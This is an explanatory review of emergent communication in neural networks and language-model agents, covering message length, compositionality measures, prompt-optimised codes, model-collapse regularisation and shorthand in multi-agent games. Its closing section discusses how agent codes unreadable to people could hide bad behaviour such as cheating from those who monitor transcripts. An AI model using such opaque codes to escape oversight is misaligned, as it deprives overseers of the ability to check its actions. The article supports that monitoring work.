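The sender received one of 1,000 inputs, whose frequencies resembled those of words in a human language. The most common input came up 13% of the time, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, including a stop symbol. Chaabouni and colleagues kept only runs in which the receiver identified over 99% of the inputs.

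People tend to use shorter words for more frequent meanings, but the networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, usually of the maximum length. Nearly all their messages were long, whereas the best code with an alphabet of five, including the stop symbol, would average about 3.5 symbols per message. The messages were also much longer than English and Arabic words of the same frequency rank. Chaabouni and colleagues cite a large survey of human and animal communication that found no significantly anti-efficient system.

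To find out why trained senders preferred long messages, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before training. Untrained senders did not have this preference. Their output was much like random typing, which produces a stop symbol fairly soon if the alphabet is small. If the sender must also use a different message for every input, random typing even follows Zipf's law, because the short messages run out first. Untrained receivers, however, tended to represent long messages more distinctly, which made it easier for senders to communicate with them. When the researchers penalised long messages, the protocols began to follow Zipf's law.

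This suggests that the difference arises because longer messages take networks no extra effort, rather than because of some deeper difference between networks and people. People also prefer longer messages in experiments where length takes no extra effort, because longer messages are easier to tell apart.

Ueda and Taniguchi offer another explanation. Without a length penalty, the usual training objective implicitly treats all messages as equally probable in advance, and most possible messages are long. With eight symbols and a stop symbol, each extra position multiplies the number of messages by eight, so seven-eighths of all possible messages have the maximum length. A penalty of α per symbol makes shorter lengths more probable in advance than longer ones only if α exceeds ln 8, about 2.1.

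They present this as an addition to the earlier explanation. It fits best if the sender's entropy bonus rewards an even spread over whole messages. But the usual bonus rewards an even spread over symbols at each step, including the stop symbol, and a sender that maximized only this bonus would type at random, like the monkey. The receiver's preference for long messages therefore still seems necessary to explain why the most frequent inputs got the longest messages.

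Long messages also give the sender more room for paraphrase. Human speakers have to pronounce every word they add, so effort limits how much they vary their wording. Without a length penalty, a sender can fill 30 positions with no extra effort, and the receiver may learn to ignore some of them. Researchers who compare paraphrase in protocols and human languages should therefore penalize length, or they may count variation that no human speaker would bother to produce.

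### Human languages and protocols side by side

| Criterion | Human languages | Invented protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Word boundaries | The next sound tends to become less predictable after a word ends | Entropy rises and falls similarly, but under ordinary training the segments failed all three tests for words; with a learned language model they passed two |
| Morphemes | Meaningless sounds form reusable units, sometimes discontinuous, as in Arabic | Units often have several symbols and usually one value, but dictionaries are large and have many synonyms |
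| Topsim | Spanish and Arabic verbs score in a range that includes 0.51 | An average of 0.25 on a comparable set of meanings, with one protocol at 0.51 |
| Fusion | Common among small grammatical attributes, rare between root and grammar | The two smallest attributes were the most fused pair in six of eight protocols |
| Variation | Mostly depends on grammar, speaker, situation or nuance | Some depends on the input and some is sampling noise; standard measures don't separate them |
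| Message length | Frequent words tend to be short | Frequent inputs get the longest messages unless length has a cost |

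## Codes that language-model agents develop

Unlike the networks in the experiments described so far, which started without any language, a large language model has already learned several from its training text. If two language models develop a code with reusable parts, they may simply have carried over structure from English.

Language-model agents also adapt differently from other neural agents. Experimenters often keep the weights fixed, or "frozen", and change only the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. The prompt can contain examples from earlier rounds, a list of words, or instructions. For each code, we therefore need to ask what the models kept from human language, what they lost and what they added.

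### Invented words in a guessing game

*Shaping Shared Languages*, whose lead author is Tom Kouwenhoven, started from an unstructured language of arbitrary labels, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", for 27 pictures. Each picture showed one, two or three copies of one of three shapes in one of three colours. Players learned 15 of the labels and then took turns as sender and receiver, with the receiver choosing among four pictures. Afterwards they labelled all 27 pictures, including the 12 whose labels they had never learned.

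Fifteen pairs consisted of two people, fifteen of two copies of the language model Llama 3 70B, and fifteen of a person and the model. The model's prompt listed the learned pictures with their current labels, and each new label the model produced for a picture replaced the old one. During the game, the list also recorded whether the last exchange about each picture had succeeded.

Pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Pairs of models coordinated within the first round and then stopped improving. Mixed pairs reached 66%, and nine of the fifteen people in them believed their partner was human.

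The model changed the language even when it could have copied it. Before the game began, it had to label pictures whose labels were in its prompt, and only 45% of its answers matched those labels exactly. The languages became more structured in all three conditions, and communication tended to be more successful when topographic similarity (topsim) was higher.

Yet the models' vocabularies often shrank. By the end, about 62% of their labels were distinct, compared with 84% for people, or roughly 17 labels for 27 pictures against 23. The game may have done little to prevent this. If a sender used only nine labels and never mentioned the number of shapes, the receiver would still pick the right picture from random distractors 89% of the time, more often than the human pairs did.

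An earlier study by the same researchers passed such languages down through generations of model agents. The languages became easier to learn, but some became degenerate, with one label for many meanings. Structure also rose over generations, but this result calls for some caution. The earlier study used topsim to select which vocabularies survived, as Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) point out in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, and this selection would itself tend to raise topsim.

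The protocols that networks invent tend to have more synonymy than ambiguity, but Llama's languages had little synonymy, a fairly fixed word order and a lot of homonymy. This may be because training directly penalises those networks for ambiguous messages, while Llama was given only a record of success or failure and told that success was important.

Two details of the method complicate the comparison with people. Llama always produced its most probable label, which suppresses variation, and the human players had no such restriction. Some people also marked number by repetition, so that "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. The homonymy measure counts the same characters appearing in several positions as ambiguity, even if the players found the label clear.

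### Codes written into prompts

Anand and colleagues paired two frozen models from different companies, with GLM-5 as sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as receiver. Each object was a string of letters, and each message was a string made from two other letters. The receiver picked the object from a list, and both models learned only whether the choice was right. They could also see up to 19 earlier rounds.

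A third model, Claude Opus 4.8, read one player's scored rounds and proposed new instructions for that player, and an optimisation program kept the versions that scored best. The program ran separately for each player and never used the other player's private information.

In the first game, each object had four letters with eight possible values each, and each message had twelve symbols, each either *g* or *m*. There are therefore 4,096 objects and 4,096 messages, so a code that gives every object its own message leaves none for paraphrases. The obvious solution is a positional code, in which three symbols encode each letter. For example, the sender encoded *zjvx* as *ggm mgm gmm mmm*.

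In the second game, objects had three letters with six possible values each, and messages had eight symbols. Three letters would need nine symbols under a positional code, so that code doesn't fit. But there are 256 messages for only 216 objects, so other unambiguous codes do. One of them treats the letters as digits in base 6:

number = 36d₁ + 6d₂ + d₃

With *k* = 3, *b* = 5 and *q* = 4, the object *kbq* is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142. In binary this is 10001110, which the sender writes as *wpppwwwp*, using *w* for 1 and *p* for 0. Anand and colleagues call this a place-value code.

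The table shows accuracy on objects the players had not seen. A receiver can beat chance without knowing the code, because an object with repeated letters often gets a message with repeated blocks. The "no code" row gives the accuracy of guessing from this repetition alone.

| Instructions | Earlier rounds visible in the test | Positional game | Place-value game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 33.3% | 4.1% |
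| Original | Yes | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| Optimised without earlier rounds | No | 45.1% | 4.8% |
| Optimised with earlier rounds | Yes | 89.2% | 8.8% |
| Optimised with earlier rounds | No | 90.6% | 11.2% |
| Chance | | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| No code | | 58.9% | 5.6% |

In the positional game, the two players clearly developed a shared code. They could use it without seeing earlier rounds because their instructions contained it. By contrast, Chaabouni and colleagues' small recurrent networks could not learn when each input had only one possible message. But those networks had to reconstruct the input, while the language models only had to choose among eight candidates.

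#### Topsim against a perfect code

The invented positional code had a topsim of 0.472, which is 95% of the 0.498 that a perfect positional code scores on the same objects. Even a perfect code scores well below the maximum of 1 because changing one letter can change one, two or three symbols. The invented code's posdis was 0.853, and the sender used its usual block for a given letter in about 95% of cases.

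The place-value code shows a more serious problem with raw scores. A perfect version scores only 0.183 on topsim and 0.329 on posdis, even though it has no synonyms or free order and one short rule generates every message. The scores are low because individual symbols don't correspond to individual letters. Changing *kbq* to *jbq* lowers the encoded number from 142 to 106, which changes four of the message's eight symbols.

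A code can therefore score low even when it has structure and no hidden variation. Whether the place-value code is compositional depends on the definition. It fits Korbak and colleagues' formula if addition is an allowed operation, because the total is a sum of fixed amounts, one for each letter. Under Kharitonov and Baroni's narrower definition it is not compositional, because no part of the message stands for a letter on its own.

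#### Why the place-value code was hard to find

The receiver could apply the place-value rule but had difficulty discovering it. When Anand and colleagues gave the receiver the sender's rule, its accuracy was 96.8%. There are 5,760 possible place-value rules, and three successful rounds are enough to identify the right one in 69% of cases. But the players succeeded in only 30 of 471 ordinary rounds, so the receiver saw an average of 1.17 successes among its 19 visible rounds.

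Anand and colleagues then penalised the sender for using one message for two objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory for longer, and optimised the sender before the receiver. The sender settled on a usable rule in four of seven attempts. With such a sender, one of ten runs reached 87.8% accuracy on new objects, and the other nine averaged 14.1%. When GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote the instructions, all four runs succeeded and averaged 87.3%.

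One partly successful receiver's instructions divided the message into groups of three, three and two symbols, one group for each of the object's letters. The optimiser had imposed this positional structure on a code that had none. This may reflect a bias towards codes with separate parts, like the words of a sentence, but it is also the simplest guess given that objects have three letters.

Much of the structure in both games probably came from the models' training. The positional code listed the eight values in order and numbered them in binary, and the place-value code used ordinary arithmetic. Human text contains many explanations of both methods. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how much of the structure came from training. In most runs the same model also rewrote both players' instructions, so its habits may have helped the two sets agree even though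 the players came from different companies.

### Do language models regularise as people do?

People often make unpredictable variation in a language more regular as they pass it on. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for similar changes in language models that learn from their own output. Unlike the frozen models, these had their weights updated.

The experimenters used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about seven billion weights each. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the experimenters trained a fresh copy of the original model on them.

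Rare forms disappeared before common ones, as they do when people regularise. The relationship between a form's frequency and its loss matched a curve from human data with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Inflection also became more regular in English, German and Turkish.

But the sampling method may account for part of the loss. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likelier words, and excluded the least likely words, which together make up about 5% of the probability. Suppose a model uses one of two forms 20% of the time, chooses between them at a single step, and passes on the proportions perfectly to each new model. Sampling at this temperature would reduce the rarer form to 15% after one generation, 10% after two and 6% after three. In the fourth generation its share would fall to about 3%, and the cutoff would remove it. Guo and colleagues also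 tested other temperatures, including 1, which leaves the proportions unchanged.

Learners can also regularise a language without losing its rare forms. Smith and Wonnacott's human learners kept more than one plural marker but made the choice between them predictable, so a matching curve for the loss of rare forms doesn't show that models and people regularise in the same way.

To measure compositionality in English, Guo and colleagues adapted topsim to compare how similar sentences are in who did what to whom with how similar they are in grammatical pattern. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33, so the initial rise did not come only from removing irregularities in the original text.

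Guo and colleagues then kept only 70% of the passages in each generation. Compositionality still declined when they chose the passages at random, but it held up when a larger model chose those that worked best for answering questions, drawing consistent inferences and writing summaries. They attribute the difference to a need to communicate. They argue that learning makes a language simpler, but that simplification eventually removes useful distinctions if no reader has to understand the text. The shrinking vocabularies in the guessing game fit this explanation, since that game also required little precision.

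### Shorthand under time pressure

Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) use GlossoGen, an open-source platform released in September, to study how codes change when language models have to cooperate. The platform gives agents a reason to be brief.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by three members of the project, describes the main task. A cube-shaped alien called a Veyru, which emits sounds and colours, falls ill on Earth. A stranger can see its symptoms but knows nothing about its anatomy, while a doctor on the phone knows the medicine but can't see the patient. Information has to flow in both directions, unlike in Lewis's signalling game. The patient gets worse if the stranger and doctor take too long, so they have a reason to keep their messages short. Another task is a version of "spot the difference".

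The agents start in English and develop shorthand. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues identify three things that were essential for such changes:

- pressure to communicate efficiently;
- sufficiently strong models;
- a "postmortem" stage, in which the agents can discuss what happened and agree on conventions.

The pressure for efficiency matches a 2019 finding by Chaabouni and colleagues, whose networks produced short messages for frequent inputs only when length was penalized. Language models can also use a postmortem to agree that one string will replace another, which those networks could not do because they had no language in which to negotiate.

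#### Is the shorthand compositional?

A code can be very short without having any internal structure. If the doctor had only 500 possible instructions, two letters would be enough to give each one its own arbitrary label, because there are 676 two-letter strings.

A compositional shorthand might use one character for the treatment, one for the dose and one for the timing. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the agents' languages were compositional and "morphologically productive", meaning the agents could build new forms from existing pieces.

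New agents could also learn a code from usage alone, without a postmortem. Weaker models that could not develop a code could learn one from stronger models. We would expect this of a code with reusable parts, since Chaabouni and colleagues found that new receivers learn compositional protocols faster. Such learning is weaker evidence of composition by itself, because a capable model could also memorise a short list of arbitrary labels.

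Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also report that these languages depart from the English that the models learned in training. But a code can look nothing like English and still keep its structure, which matters for how we interpret the composition. If each piece of the shorthand replaces an English word and the pieces follow English order, the agents have only removed redundancy from a structure they already had. Distinctions that English does not normally mark, or rules for combining pieces that don't follow English grammar, would be evidence of something newer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say that people could not understand the agents' languages, but either kind of code could be unreadable to an outsider. Old telegraph codes were unreadable too, although they only abbreviated ordinary messages.

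The time pressure probably also reduces paraphrase. The doctor can word an instruction in many ways in English, but when every character takes time, a second wording has little value and makes the code harder to remember. The agents would then lose much of the variation in English while keeping at least some of its composition. Conklin and Smith found nearly the opposite in trained networks, where variation grew with network size and structure was hard to see.

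### Press reports of secret languages

In the same month, news outlets reported on a separate experiment by Emergence, an AI company in New York, which placed agents in simulated towns and did not test a signalling game. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) covers it, although the article itself describes shared slang and obscure phrases. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) uses a similar headline. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a report by the news site ummid, is about GlossoGen and describes agents that "stop using English".

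*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports that agents in Emergence's towns began to call independent reviewers "cold hands" and to say "the ledger remembers" to mean that an agent's past actions would count against it. The experimenters neither told the agents to invent expressions nor rewarded them for it. The study followed eight small populations over days and weeks. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary on the Guardian's report, says the agents used "the ledger remembers" more than five thousand times.

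These expressions consist of English words in English grammar. "Cold hands" is an idiom, like "high seas", because readers can't work out that it means "independent reviewers" from the meanings of "cold" and "hands". The agents added non-compositional expressions to a compositional language, as human professions often do. They also added paraphrases, since English already had ways to say that past actions count. But Baronchelli notes that some expressions became patterns for new ones, so part of the jargon was productive.

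"Secret" is therefore a poor description of the codes in both experiments, since neither code's origin requires an intention to hide anything. GlossoGen's shorthand arose because brevity helped with the task, and Emergence's phrases spread without any reward. Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) uses the more accurate word "jargon". Such codes can still be hard to read, and the people who ran both experiments take that difficulty seriously. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, said that being able to observe agents is not the same as being able to understand them.

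### What this means for reading transcripts

Many checks on AI agents depend on reading what they write. Schmidt Sciences says unreadable codes could make it harder to spot bad behaviour such as cheating, understand how a group of agents reached a result, or hand an agent's unfinished task to a person.

The severity of the problem depends on the kind of code. A compositional shorthand needs a much smaller dictionary than a list of arbitrary labels. Idioms need separate entries, as arbitrary labels do, but they are also easier to misread. A reader can tell that an unfamiliar string of characters needs explaining, but may take "cold hands" literally.

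Early records can help people interpret a code, so it helps to keep them. If agents agree on conventions in a postmortem, the record of that discussion may contain the definitions. Later agents can learn the code from usage alone, so later transcripts may contain no definitions. Weaker models have also been found to learn an established code, which suggests that a model could help people translate it, although somebody would still have to check the translations against what the agents do.

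Optimised prompts can be easier to inspect than transcripts, because a successful prompt may contain the whole code in plain English, whereas an observer has to reconstruct a trained network's code from its messages. However, a model may not follow its written rule. In one condition of the place-value game, the sender's instructions set out a base-6 method, but its messages fitted a place-value rule for only 75% of the objects. A reader who trusted the instructions would have misread many of the rest. The written rule therefore has to be tested against real messages, like any other proposed dictionary.
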